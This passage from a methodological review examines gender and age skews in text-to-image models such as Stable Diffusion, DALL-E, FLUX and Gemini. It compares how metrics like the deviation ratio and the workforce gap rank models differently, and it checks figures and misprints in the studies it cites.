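They call the first bracket guidance bias and the second model bias. They tested 33 occupations on FLUX.2 at five guidance scales from 1 (no guidance) to 5. For the average occupation, the share of women varied by 15.9 percentage points across the scales, and its largest distance from parity was 44.3 points. The average distance without guidance must therefore have been at least 44.3 − 15.9 = 28.4 points. Guidance makes a substantial difference, but most of the skew is present without it. That remaining skew includes whatever the model learned from its training images, because the calculation uses parity as its target.

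Guidance may also help explain why five generators in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) exaggerated male majorities in the US workforce more consistently than female ones.

### What the training data leave unexplained

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison between image data and Stable Diffusion's output. It labels the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a smaller dataset related to LAION-5B, and classifies 42% as men and 35% as women. For each of 2,261 social categories, including occupations and roles like "sailor" and "homeowner", it calculates the share of women in images whose captions contain the word. It then uses Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 to generate images of the same categories.

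A straight-line fit from the training shares accounted for 64% of the variation between categories in version 1.1 and 63% in version 1.4. This is strong evidence that the data largely determine which occupations lean towards women and which towards men, but it does not mean that the data cause 63% of the skew. If a model doubled every category's distance from parity, a straight line would fit perfectly, even though half the skew would come from the model.

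Curved fits improved the prediction by only one to three percentage points. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining variation comes from indirect links, in which a word picks up a gender association from words that often appear beside it. Their comparison includes captions that state a gender, so the mismatch Seshadri and colleagues identified may account for some of the variation too. LAION-400M also only approximates Stable Diffusion's training images.

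Prompt wording still affects amplification after the caption corrections. With both corrections applied, version 1.4's amplification was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "a portrait photo of", the latter down from 17.57. Women made up 29.2% of attorneys in the training images, but 9.4% of those the model generated with the portrait prompt and 65.1% with "at work".

Five occupations had a different majority gender in the generated images than in the training images, under every prompt and in both versions of Stable Diffusion. Assistants and authors went from mostly men to mostly women, while dentists, painters and supervisors went from mostly women to mostly men. Women made up 65.2% of supervisors in the training images but between 4.8% and 18.3% in the images generated by version 1.4. Seshadri and colleagues do not explain these reversals, and they excluded the five occupations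 from their averages, including the remaining 4.35 points.

OpenAI trained Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, on a different set of images and captions, which it has not published. Researchers therefore cannot compare the encoder with its training data the way they did for the rest of the model.

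## Four Stable Diffusion versions compared with the US workforce

A comparison with training images works only when researchers can see those images. The workforce can serve as a target for any model, because the US government publishes the share of women in hundreds of occupations every year. Gupta and Brown used it to compare four versions of one model family: Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium. Their main measure is the workforce gap:

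workforce gap = percentage of women in the images − percentage of women in the occupation

The gap is negative when the images show a smaller share of women than the occupation has. It can rank occupations very differently from the deviation ratio. Women held 4.3% of US construction trade jobs in 2025, according to the Institute for Women's Policy Research fact sheet *Numbers Matter Women Working in Construction in 2025* (2026). In all four versions, 97% to 100% of the construction workers were men, so the gap is only −1 to −4 points, while the deviation ratio is at least 0.94. Women make up 82% of American social workers but only 22% of those in version 2.1's images, which gives a moderate deviation ratio of 0.56 but a large gap of −60 points. Gupta and Brown misprint this gap as −62.

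### Twenty occupations in four versions

The ten historically male occupations include pilot and judge, and the ten historically female occupations include librarian and florist. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images, 100 for each occupation and version, all with a guidance scale of 7.5 and 30 steps. The program DeepFace labelled each person as a man or a woman, and the workforce shares came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for 2023.

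Men appeared in 76.4% of the images. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 75.4% to 77.3% for a sample of this size. The printed interval, 75.1% to 78.7%, is not centred on the estimate. A list of occupations with more care jobs would probably have produced a lower percentage of men.

About 95% of the images for the historically male jobs showed men, and the share for programmers, firefighters and engineers was at least 94% in every version. Men were also the majority, at 57.6%, in the images for the historically female jobs. They made up 80 to 92% of the cleaners, depending on the version, and 52 to 70% of the hair stylists, although 92% of American hair stylists are women. In 16 of the 80 combinations of occupation and version, the share of men was within 9.8 percentage points of 50%, which is the margin of error for 100 images, so it is unclear whether men or women were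 the majority in those cases.

The table gives the averages for each version. The deviation ratio is the average distance from parity divided by 50.

| Version | Men in the images | Distance from parity | Deviation ratio | Workforce gap | Gap in historically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | 0.58 | −27.1 | −41.1 |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | 0.63 | −27.6 | −39.8 |
| XL | 81.0% | 32.5 | 0.65 | −31.2 | −45.9 |
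| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | 0.58 | −20.4 | −26.0 |

Versions 1.5 and 2.1 have almost the same share of men. XL is the most skewed of the four on every measure in the table, although it is one of the most widely used. Gupta and Brown call its continued popularity a deployment gap, because both its predecessor and its successor are less skewed.

All the images were 512 × 512 pixels, the standard size for version 1.5 and for the variant of 2.1 in the test. XL and 3 Medium normally produce images of about 1024 × 1024, so some of the difference between the versions could come from running these two at a smaller size than normal.

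### Did version 3 Medium improve on version 1.5?

The average occupation was 28.9 points from an even split in the older version and 29.1 points in the newer one, so the newer version was no closer to parity. Its gap from the US workforce did narrow, by 6.7 points.

The two averages use different targets, but they also treat signs differently. Distance from parity discards the sign, while the workforce gap keeps it, so a positive gap in one job can cancel a negative gap in another. Separating the two choices gives four measures instead of two:

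| Average over the 20 occupations | Version 1.5 | Version 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women minus 50%, with sign | −27.0 | −20.1 |
| Distance from parity, without sign | 28.9 | 29.1 |
| Workforce gap, with sign | −27.1 | −20.4 |
| Distance from the workforce, without sign | at least 27.1 | 20.4 to about 24 |

When deviations keep their signs, it hardly matters whether the target is the workforce share or 50%, and both measures improve by about 7 points. Women's workforce shares in these 20 occupations average 50.35%, so subtracting them gives almost the same average deviation as subtracting 50% each time.

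If the signs of the gaps are ignored, the choice of target changes the result, because version 3 Medium is closer to the workforce than version 1.5 but no closer to parity. Gupta and Brown do not give the average unsigned distance from the workforce, but their other figures put limits on it. Ignoring signs cannot make the average gap smaller, so version 1.5 must be at least 27.1 points away. For version 3 Medium, the only occupation that could have a positive gap is mechanic. Women averaged 5% of that version's images for the ten historically male jobs. Even if nearly all of those women were mechanics, the average distance would rise only from 20.4 to about 24 points.

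Stable Diffusion 3 Medium shows more women than version 1.5, but almost all of the increase is in historically female jobs. Based on calculations from the published averages, about 94% of version 1.5's images of historically male jobs show men, as do about 60% of its images of historically female jobs. For version 3 Medium, the figures are about 95% and 45%. The gap between the two groups of jobs grew from about 34 percentage points to 50, compared with 61 in the US workforce.

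A made-up example shows why the deviation ratio can miss such a change. Women are 65% of American florists. If women were 35% of the florists in one version's images and 65% in the next version's, the deviation ratio would be 0.30 for both, but the workforce gap would go from −30 points to zero.

Among the real results, teachers changed the most clearly. Men made up 76 to 83% of teachers in the three earlier versions and 45% in version 3 Medium, which is closer to both targets. Pilots shifted toward men instead. Women made up 12 to 20% of pilots in the earlier versions, more than the 9% in the workforce, but only 2% in version 3 Medium.

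*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, scored 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024 and reached a more hopeful conclusion, that general-purpose models were becoming "progressively less biased". But its test did not involve gender. Each model had to produce pictures of 100 random objects, and the score depended on, among other things, how often the pictures left out the object or added things the prompt had not mentioned, so a model could improve on this test and still draw every programmer as a man.

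### Matching a prompt to an occupation

A workforce gap requires a workforce figure for every prompt, and the government's categories do not always correspond to everyday words. "Cleaner" is the hardest case. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has one category for janitors and building cleaners, in which about 29% are women, and another for maids and housekeeping cleaners, in which about 89% are. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. Between 8% and 20% of the cleaners in the images were women, so the gap depends heavily on the reference:

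| Reference for "cleaner" | Women in the workforce | Workforce gap |
|---|---|---|
| Janitors and building cleaners | 29% | −9 to −21 |
| Weighted average | 46% | −26 to −38 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 89% | −69 to −81 |

The images show too few women whichever reference is used, but the shortfall ranges from small to very large depending on the reference. The weighted average also complicates the overall results, because it puts women at 46% of cleaners, a slight male majority, yet cleaning is counted among the ten historically female occupations. Excluding cleaning lowers the share of men in the images for historically female jobs from 57.6% to 54.3%.

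The reference figure for "scientist" is 48%, the share of women in the life, physical and social sciences combined. Women are about 20% of physicists, half of biologists and three quarters of psychologists, and a picture of a person in a lab coat could show any of the three. The ambiguity matters less for this prompt because women made up only 1 to 18% of the scientists in the images, below even the figure for physicists. The government has no category for "babysitter", so Gupta and Brown used childcare workers, 94% of whom are women, although the prompt may suggest a narrower role.

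Even a clear occupation has more than one possible reference figure. The comparison used 22% women for computer programmers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by occupation, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, and sex* lists 18.5% for 2025, along with 20.3% for software developers and 36.8% for web developers. Version 3 Medium generated no female programmers, so its gap could range from −18.5 to −36.8 points, depending on the year and on which of these jobs "programmer" means. The deviation ratio avoids this problem because it uses the same target for every occupation.

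### How much the wording matters

Gupta and Brown measured sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of the share of men across their five templates. The average was 9.6 percentage points in version 1.5, 12.0 in both 2.1 and XL, and 13.3 in 3 Medium. The average was higher for historically female jobs than for historically male ones in every version.

Each template had only 20 images per occupation, so chance accounts for some of this variation. Even if wording had no effect, the five percentages would have a standard deviation of about 11 points for a model that drew men half the time, and about 4 points for one that drew men 97% of the time. The historically female jobs were much closer to an even split, so they would have scored higher from chance alone. But chance is a poor explanation for the increase from version 1.5 to 3 Medium. The average distance from parity is nearly the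 same in both, so the variation due to chance should be similar.

Gupta and Brown recommend testing at least three to five templates. The results of an English-only audit also may not apply to prompts in other languages. Researchers in Darmstadt and Munich found that the prompt's language affects both the direction and the strength of the gender skew, according to TU Darmstadt's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025).

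### Do men really outnumber women in historically female jobs?

Other studies agree that image generators draw too few women in historically male jobs. The male majority in historically female jobs is much less certain, because studies disagree about nurses. Gupta and Brown report that 40% of the nurses from Stable Diffusion XL were men. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, tested the same model with the prompt "a nurse", labelled the images by hand and found no men. Vandewiele and colleagues found no men among 3,000 nurses from six models, including XL.

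Version 3 Medium has the same problem. In Gupta and Brown's images, 58% of its nurses were women. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports an average of about 96% women in nursing jobs across five models, including version 3 Medium. Even if the other four models' images showed only women, the share for version 3 Medium would have to be at least 80% to produce that average.

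The findings also differ for other jobs. Orgad and colleagues found that 84.8% of the teachers generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 were women, while Gupta and Brown found that at least 76% of those from the closely related version 1.5 were men. In Hammad and Sowah's test of Stable Diffusion XL, neither teachers nor hair stylists differed significantly from an even gender split, but Gupta and Brown report that at least 76% of the teachers and 69% of the hair stylists from the same model were men.

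Different prompts and the small image size may explain part of this. Another likely cause is that DeepFace labels some women as men. Researchers can detect such errors by comparing automatic labels with human ones, as *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models? (2025)* does for 6,000 images, but Gupta and Brown checked only 50 images by hand. These errors would inflate the 57.6% figure and make the workforce gaps in historically female jobs look larger than they are. The comparison between versions is somewhat more reliable because DeepFace labelled all of them, as long as it made similar mistakes on each version's images.

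### A larger set of occupations

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* covers 575 occupations, 365 of which have US workforce data. Its results therefore depend less on the choice of jobs than results from a list of 20 would. It subtracts the image figures from the workforce figures, so the signs of its gaps need reversing before they can be compared with those above.

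A workforce gap can have the same sign whether a model exaggerates a majority or reduces it. If women make up 20% of an occupation's workforce and 5% of the people in its images, the gap is −15 points, and the model has amplified the male majority. If women make up 80% of the workforce and 65% of the people in the images, the gap is also −15 points, but the model has reduced the female majority. Amplifying a female majority produces a positive gap.

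The five models almost always amplified male majorities, which supports the results for programmers, engineers and firefighters with evidence from many more jobs. The study reports that model families differed on female majorities, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large does not fit this pattern well. Its results were nearly evenly split, amplifying a female majority in 94 of the 365 occupations and reducing one in 84.

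Gupta and Brown's results look quite different from those for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, because almost all of their gaps are negative, in historically female jobs as well as male ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is newer than any of their four models, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But the two results and the figures for nurses make it hard to accept that image generators show too few women in every kind of job. The evidence for this is strong only in jobs where men are already the majority.

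### OpenAI's image generators

Hammad and Sowah compared XL with Stable Cascade (from the same company), Meta's Emu and OpenAI's DALL-E 3. They report generating 50 images of each of 30 professions with each model. Some of their percentages, such as 65% and 73%, are impossible with 50 images, and their significance tests match samples of 100, so the actual number is uncertain. Most of the skews they found are too large for this uncertainty to matter.

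DALL-E 3 drew more women than men in 28 of the 30 professions. The results for chief executives show how this affects the two measures. Women made up 33.0% of US chief executives in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics average for the year.

| Model | Women among CEOs | Deviation ratio | Workforce gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0% | 1.00 | −33 |
| Stable Cascade | 0% | 1.00 | −33 |
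| DALL-E 3 | 78% | 0.56 | +45 |

DALL-E 3 is the closest of the three to parity and the furthest from the workforce. The choice of target alone reverses the ranking here, because each row covers a single occupation and gaps in different jobs can't cancel out.

OpenAI's system automatically rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 generated the picture, so the prompts that reached the model were not neutral. In one example, "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a white coat. When Hammad and Sowah added a request to leave the prompt unchanged, the system still rewrote it, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his forties. Their figures therefore measure the whole product and can't be used to infer what the image model would have drawn from the original prompts.

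The size of the overcorrection also depends on the reference figure. DALL-E 3 showed 73% of pilots as women, which Hammad and Sowah compared with a figure of 5.8% from an association of women airline pilots, a gap of +67 points. It showed 76% of scientists as women, which they compared with a UNESCO figure of 30%, a gap of +46. The gap for scientists would have been +28 if they had used Gupta and Brown's figure of 48%.

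Gupta and Brown also ran a small test of a later OpenAI model, GPT-image-1. They generated 20 images for each of five occupations, using only the template "a photo of a".

| Occupation | Men, GPT-image-1 | Men, four Stable Diffusion versions |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 80% | 97–100% |
| Construction worker | 100% | 97–100% |
| Firefighter | 70% | 94–100% |
| Cleaner | 65% | 80–92% |
| Nurse | 35% | 35–42% |

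These percentages add up to 70 men in 100 images. Gupta and Brown give the total as 68.5%, which cannot be right because a share of 100 images must be a whole percentage. The four Stable Diffusion versions averaged about 84% men for the same occupations, roughly 14 points more than 70%. Gupta and Brown call the effect small because Cramér's V, a standard measure of association, is only 0.080. But V tends to be low when one group is much larger than the other, and here the groups are 100 and 2,000 images.

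The GPT-image-1 test was presented as exploratory, and its design supports only that use. The margin of error is about 20 points for firefighters, cleaners and nurses, and the test used one template, while the Stable Diffusion figures come from five. The lower share of men among programmers and firefighters is a reason to run a full audit of GPT-image-1. All 20 construction workers were men, so that occupation showed no improvement.

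## Images of surgeons in different models

The workforce target for images of surgeons depends heavily on whether it includes trainees. Women made up 35.8% of surgical trainees but 14.7% of attending surgeons, who have completed their training, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges. In May 2023, researchers compared both groups with images from DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. They added each of eight surgical specialties to the prompt "a photo of the face of a" and analysed 100 images per specialty from each generator, 2,400 in total. Seven reviewers sorted the images by perceived gender and race.

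| Generator | Women in the images | Deviation ratio | Gap from attending surgeons | Gap from trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 15.9% | 0.68 | +1.2 | −19.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 1.8% | 0.96 | −12.9 | −34.0 |
| Midjourney | 0% | 1.00 | −14.7 | −35.8 |

DALL-E 2's surgeons were statistically indistinguishable from attending surgeons, but the share of women was less than half that among trainees. Its deviation ratio of 0.68 is far from parity but close to the 0.71 that a generator would get by exactly matching the share of women among attending surgeons. In another 1,200 images, the prompt included a country. Naming Nigeria or China produced more non-White surgeons but no more women.

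Other tests from the same period gave broadly similar results for DALL-E 2. *Generative AI in Medicine*, which used 100 images per specialty, found a smaller share of women than among American trainees in most specialties, including general surgery. *Assessment of the bias of artificial intelligence generated images* (2023) reports that women made up 28.1% of surgeons from DALL-E 2 and 12.5% from Midjourney, with 32 images from each. The margin of error for DALL-E 2 is about 16 percentage points, so its figure is compatible with 15.9%. Midjourney's four women in 32 images are not compatible with none in 800, which suggests that the prompt or the version made a difference.

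### Newer generators

Later audits cover more models, most of which still generate images of surgeons almost exclusively as men. Hammad and Sowah used the prompt "a surgeon". The table's figures from Vandewiele and colleagues are for the prompt "a portrait of a surgeon", without an added adjective. Both teams labelled the images by hand.

| Generator | Women among surgeons | Deviation ratio | Tested by |
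|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 0% | 1.00 | Vandewiele and colleagues |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 0% | 1.00 | Vandewiele and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image | 0% | 1.00 | Vandewiele and colleagues |
| Stable Cascade | 0% | 1.00 | Hammad and Sowah |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0% | 1.00 | Vandewiele and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2% | 0.96 | Hammad and Sowah |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2% | 0.96 | Vandewiele and colleagues |
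| Emu | 18% | 0.64 | Hammad and Sowah |
| DALL-E 3 | 82% | 0.64 | Hammad and Sowah |
| FLUX.1-dev | 83% | 0.66 | Vandewiele and colleagues |

The two results for Stable Diffusion XL are nearly the same, although audits of the model differ widely in their results for nurses and teachers. DALL-E changed the most, with the share of women rising from 15.9% in version 2 to 82% in version 3, but its deviation ratio only fell from 0.68 to 0.64.

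OpenAI's automatic rewriting of prompts probably explains much of the change in DALL-E. It cannot explain FLUX's results, because Vandewiele and colleagues ran FLUX on their own computers with no hidden step between the prompt and the model. Only 10% of FLUX's cardiologists were women, so it does not draw women in every senior medical job. The share of women among its surgeons also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. It was 95% with "a beautiful portrait" and 33% with "a corporate portrait". HunyuanImage, HiDream and Qwen-Image drew only male surgeons with all five wordings.

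The product through which a model is used also matters. Hartley and Fisher (2025), in *Seeing Is Believing?*, tested Microsoft Designer, which used DALL-E 3, and another free tool, DeepAI. They generated 1,200 images for 30 medical specialties with the prompt "Face of a [specialty]". Only 21% of the doctors from Microsoft Designer were women. Hammad and Sowah used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's API and report that women made up 82% of doctors and 82% of surgeons. The prompts also differed, so it is unclear from these two audits how much of the gap came from the product.

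Hartley and Fisher compared the images with the doctors who entered specialist training in England between 2021 and 2023, 53% of whom were women. Neither tool produced an image of a female orthopaedic surgeon or urologist. In plastic surgery, women were over-represented in the two tools' combined images, while their share in Microsoft Designer's images alone matched the recruitment data. A figure for "a surgeon" can therefore hide large differences between specialties.

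There is less evidence on the newest versions of the three generators from 2023. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* tested DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.0 and Stable Diffusion 3.0 on critical care doctors rather than surgeons. DALL-E's images had the highest share of women and Midjourney's the lowest, the same order as for surgeons in 2023.

OpenAI's later system seems to have moved back towards showing men. Heer-Stavert's *What Does a Doctor Look Like?* found that women made up 25% of 24 ChatGPT images of British and American doctors, appearing in specialties such as obstetrics and paediatrics. BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical workforce statistics and may reinforce prejudice* gives the date as December 2025 and the version as GPT-5.1 Thinking. Even with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, the share of women is far below 82%.

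### Surgeons behind masks

Image models usually show a face when prompted for a portrait, but they may not when prompted for an operation. For T2I-BiasBench, Jaiswal and colleagues used the prompt "A doctor performing surgery in a hospital". They planned to generate 100 images with each of three open models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two compact models, BK-SDM Base and Koala Lightning. For comparison, they used 15 images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

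A language model wrote a caption for each image, and a program labelled gender by searching the caption for gendered words. If it found none, it recorded the gender as unknown. The methods section names ChatGPT-5 as the captioning model, but the limitations section names Gemini. If Gemini wrote the captions, it also described the images it had generated itself.

Of the surgeon images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 24 were labelled male, 34 female and 42 unknown. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the unknowns to surgical masks, caps and gowns. Their procedure cannot confirm this, because an image captioned only as "a surgeon" is labelled unknown whether or not the face is visible. The prompt alone does not explain the unknowns, since their share was 10% for BK-SDM, 3% for Koala and zero for Gemini.

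The program also searched for female words before male ones. Jaiswal and colleagues did this to avoid finding "man" inside "woman", but their search already prevented that error by matching only whole words. When a caption mentions both genders, the program could count a male surgeon operating on a woman as female, so the 34% may overstate the share of female surgeons.

### Counting the unreadable images

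The Stable Diffusion counts give three different scores, depending on what happens to the 42 unknown images:

- **Parity difference, 0.10.** This is the share of women minus the share of men, without the sign: |0.34 − 0.24|. The unknown images stay in the total but count for neither gender.
- **Deviation ratio without the unknown images, 0.17.** Men are 24 of the 58 readable images, or 41.4%, and |2 × 0.414 − 1| = 0.17.
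- **Deviation ratio with the unknown images in the total, 0.52.** Men are 24% of all 100 images, and |2 × 0.24 − 1| = 0.52. The same calculation for women gives 0.32, and the deviation ratio takes the larger value.

With two genders and no unknown images, all three calculations would agree. A simple relation connects the first two:

parity difference = share of readable images × deviation ratio of the readable images

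For Stable Diffusion, 0.58 × 0.172 = 0.10. Because of this relation, hidden faces can make a model look fair. If a model draws nine men for every woman, its parity difference is 0.80 when every face is readable, 0.40 when half are, and 0.08 when a tenth are.

In this test, however, masks explain only a small part of the low score. Removing the unknown images raises the score from 0.10 to 0.17, still far below Koala's 0.88. Chance could also account for the 0.17, since a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 on average with 58 readable images.

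Leaving out the unknown images means assuming that they contain the same mix of women and men as the others. That may be wrong, for instance if a captioning model recognises masked women more easily than masked men. The deviation ratio could range from zero, if 26 of the 42 unknown surgeons were men and 16 were women, to 0.52, if all 42 were women. The table gives this range for each model.

| Model | Men | Women | Unknown | Parity difference | Deviation ratio, readable images | Possible range |
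|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 24% | 34% | 42% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 to 0.52 |
| BK-SDM Base | 57% | 33% | 10% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.34 |
| Koala Lightning | 91% | 6% | 3% | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Koala's images are more skewed than Stable Diffusion's under any assumption about the unknown surgeons. It is uncertain whether Stable Diffusion's or BK-SDM's images are more skewed because their ranges overlap.

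Jaiswal and colleagues rank the models by a composite score, which their paper defines as

composite = (parity difference + (1 − H) + CAS) / 3

H is the normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the images are spread over the groups, from 0 for a single group to 1 for equal shares. CAS is the proportion of stereotyped terms among selected words in the captions. The T2I-BiasBench dashboard gives Stable Diffusion a score of 0.0614 and an entropy of 1.549. Dividing that entropy by 1.585, the maximum for three groups, gives H = 0.977. The average of 0.10 and 0.023 (1 − H) is 0.0614, so the calculation evidently left out CAS and divided by two. The same formula reproduces the scores of 0.20 for BK-SDM, 0.76 for Koala and 1.00 for Gemini.

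The entropy calculation counts "unknown" as a third gender. Images whose gender can't be identified therefore lower the composite score in two ways, by reducing the parity difference and by making the images seem more diverse.

Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that hiding faces is not the same as balancing them, but they recommend adding protective equipment to prompts to reduce bias. They did not compare prompts with and without such equipment. Even if adding it lowered the bias score, the model might still draw the same kinds of people, and the method would be useless to anyone who needs an image of a recognisable person.

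Other audits remove unreadable images instead. Hartley and Fisher excluded 25 of their 1,200 images, some because of surgical masks and others because the head was a skull X-ray. If all 25 had shown women, the overall share of men would have fallen only from 82% to about 80%. Hammad and Sowah kept 93 of a planned 200 images of astronauts, whose helmets often hid the face. Vandewiele and colleagues replaced 68 of 15,000 images because they showed either no person or both a man and a woman. When masks obscured a surgeon's features, the team voted on the gender and always agreed.

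*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* also excludes unclear images from its score. Human labellers could not determine a gender in 12.48% of its 6,000 images. This share can vary with the prompt. In *Beyond Content* (2025), it was 8.9% for Italian prompts and 0.2% for English ones. If an audit publishes its counts of male, female and unclear images, readers can calculate the score with or without the unclear ones.

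### Why only women scores the same as only men

All 15 of Gemini's surgeons were women. This sample is large enough to establish a strong skew, because if fewer than about 82% of the surgeons Gemini generates were women, the probability of getting 15 women out of 15 would be below 5%. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the result to safety training, but they had no version of Gemini without that training for comparison.

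The composite score for Gemini is 1.00, the worst possible. A set with only men would get the same score, because the parity difference is an absolute value and the entropy is zero whenever one group fills all the images. Equal scores are correct for a measure of distance from parity, since each set shows only one gender.

Jaiswal and colleagues point instead to a second measure, which they call bias amplification and which adds up each group's distance from an equal share. Gemini's value is 0.00, and they take this as confirmation that the model does not reinforce a stereotype. The value is zero because the calculation includes only the groups that appear in the images. With one group, an equal share is 100%, so the distance is zero, and a set with only men would also get 0.00. Counting both genders gives 1.00. The measure also doesn't use any training data, so Koala's value of 1.15 means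 that its images are far from equal shares, not that the model exaggerates what it learned.

The T2I-BiasBench page for Gemini suggests |share of men − 0.5| as a directional alternative that would give a much lower score. But this formula also discards the sign, so it gives its maximum of 0.5 for both all-female and all-male sets. The paper's proposed signed deviation from 50% distinguishes them, giving −50 percentage points for Gemini's share of men and +50 for an all-male set.

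In the 2023 comparison, 14.7% of American attending surgeons were women. If that share is the target, a set of images showing only men is 14.7 percentage points below it, and a set showing only women is 85.3 points above it.

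## Age in images of occupations

Image generators can be as one-sided about age as they are about gender. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) tested DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion on more than 40 occupations. They kept the first 50 images of people for each occupation. Three paid online workers placed each person in one of four age groups: child or minor, 18 to 40, 40 to 60, or over 60. A label counted only if at least two of the three workers agreed.

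DALL-E 2 drew at least 96% of nurses, receptionists and electricians as people aged 18 to 40. The table lists the occupations that Naik and Nushi highlight for each age group. They call the over-60 group prominent in three occupations but give no percentages for that group. The entries for truck driver and tax collector are doubtful, because they elsewhere name both as examples of prompts they excluded.

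| Age group | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 40 | Nurse, receptionist, electrician, administrative assistant, customer service representative (at least 96%) | Bartender, computer programmer, telemarketer, electrician (at least 98%) |
| 40 to 60 | Chief executive, truck driver (at least 78%) | Chief executive, custodian, clergy member (at least 60%) |
| Over 60 | Clergy member, tax collector | Bus driver |

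Fifty images are enough to show a skew this large. If 48 of 50 generated nurses look 18 to 40, the share who would look that age across many more images from the same model is very unlikely to be below about 86%.

DALL-E 2 tends to draw young adults even when the prompt names no occupation. For the prompt "person", 76% of its images showed someone aged 18 to 40. Stable Diffusion drew a wider range of ages for "person", yet at least 98% of its bartenders were 18 to 40, so most of that skew must have come from the word "bartender". Words for character also affected the ages in DALL-E 2's images. Prompts for caring or altruistic people tended to produce people over 60, and prompts for lazy or ambitious people, those aged 18 to 40.

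Naik and Nushi compared gender and race with US labour statistics but gave no workforce figures for age. As a rough benchmark, if an occupation's workers were spread evenly over the ages 20 to 64, about 47% would be 40 or younger. That is half the share among the nurses in DALL-E 2's images. Real occupations differ from this benchmark, and some, such as bartending, may well attract younger people.

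### Philosophers, baristas and firefighters

More recent papers find similar stereotypes, though often in older models. In *DebFilter*, Lee and Kim (2026) examined 14 words for people in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model from 2022. The model drew philosophers and clockmakers as old, and baristas and college students as young. Lee and Kim illustrate this with sample images, which show the direction of the skew but not its size.

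Their correction method compares prompts such as "a barista making latte in a café" with the same prompt about "an old barista", and calculates how the vector for "barista" would have to change for the first prompt to produce the second picture. The change for age was nearly identical across prompts, so one prompt was enough to build the correction, whereas gender required averaging three occupations to get a stable result. The age correction also changed clothing styles, which suggests that the model associates age with clothing as well as with wrinkles and grey hair.

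Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, report how old people looked in Stable Diffusion XL images of three occupations. Two people independently labelled the people in 200 images of each occupation as young, middle-aged or elderly. Across both sets of labels, 71.75% of the nurses were young and 2% were elderly. Among firefighters, 68.5% were young and none were elderly. Among chief executives, 1.25% were young and 55.75% were elderly. About 99% of both the firefighters and the chief executives were men, so gender cannot explain the large age difference between those two groups.

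The figure for elderly chief executives is uncertain because the two labellers agreed on the age of only half of the chief executives, although they agreed on the gender of 99% of the nurses. One labeller could have called about 30% of the chief executives elderly and the other about 80%. Almost all of the disagreement must have been between "middle-aged" and "elderly", because only 5 of the 400 labels were "young". The finding that the model rarely draws a young chief executive is therefore much more reliable than the split between middle-aged and elderly.

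### Where one age group ends

Gender scores usually compare two groups, and researchers largely agree on what the groups are. Age is continuous, so every study must choose where to divide it. Naik and Nushi divide adults at 40 and 60, and Lee and Kim use 30 and 60. Other published groupings divide at 39 alone, or at 30 and 55. These choices are arbitrary, and they can change the deviation ratio more than switching models does.

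Suppose that a model generates 150 pictures of an occupation: 60 people aged 20 to 30, 75 aged 31 to 38, and 15 aged over 56. With one cut at 39, the younger group has 135 of the 150 images, or 90%, and the deviation ratio is

|0.90 − 0.50| / 0.50 = 0.80

With cuts at 30 and 55, the three shares are 40%, 50% and 10%. The group furthest from an equal share is the oldest, and the ratio is

|0.10 − 0.333| / 0.667 = 0.35

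The first score suggests a severe skew and the second a mild one, even though the pictures are the same. The second grouping splits the people in their twenties and thirties into two groups, so they look like a mixture of ages.

The next table extends the comparison to other groupings. Its last column gives the score of the imaginary occupation whose workers are spread evenly over ages 20 to 64.

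| Age groups | The 150 pictures | Even spread, 20 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 39, 40 and over | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Up to 30, 31 to 55, over 55 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Up to 30, 31 to 60, over 60 | 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Up to 40, 41 to 60, over 60 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Under 18, 18 to 40, 41 to 60, over 60 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

With age groups divided at 30 and 60, the score of the 150 pictures depends on how many of the 15 oldest people are over 60. If all of them are, the score is 0.35. The pictures would then count as more balanced than a set with every working age in equal numbers, which scores 0.50, even though they show nobody aged 39 to 56.

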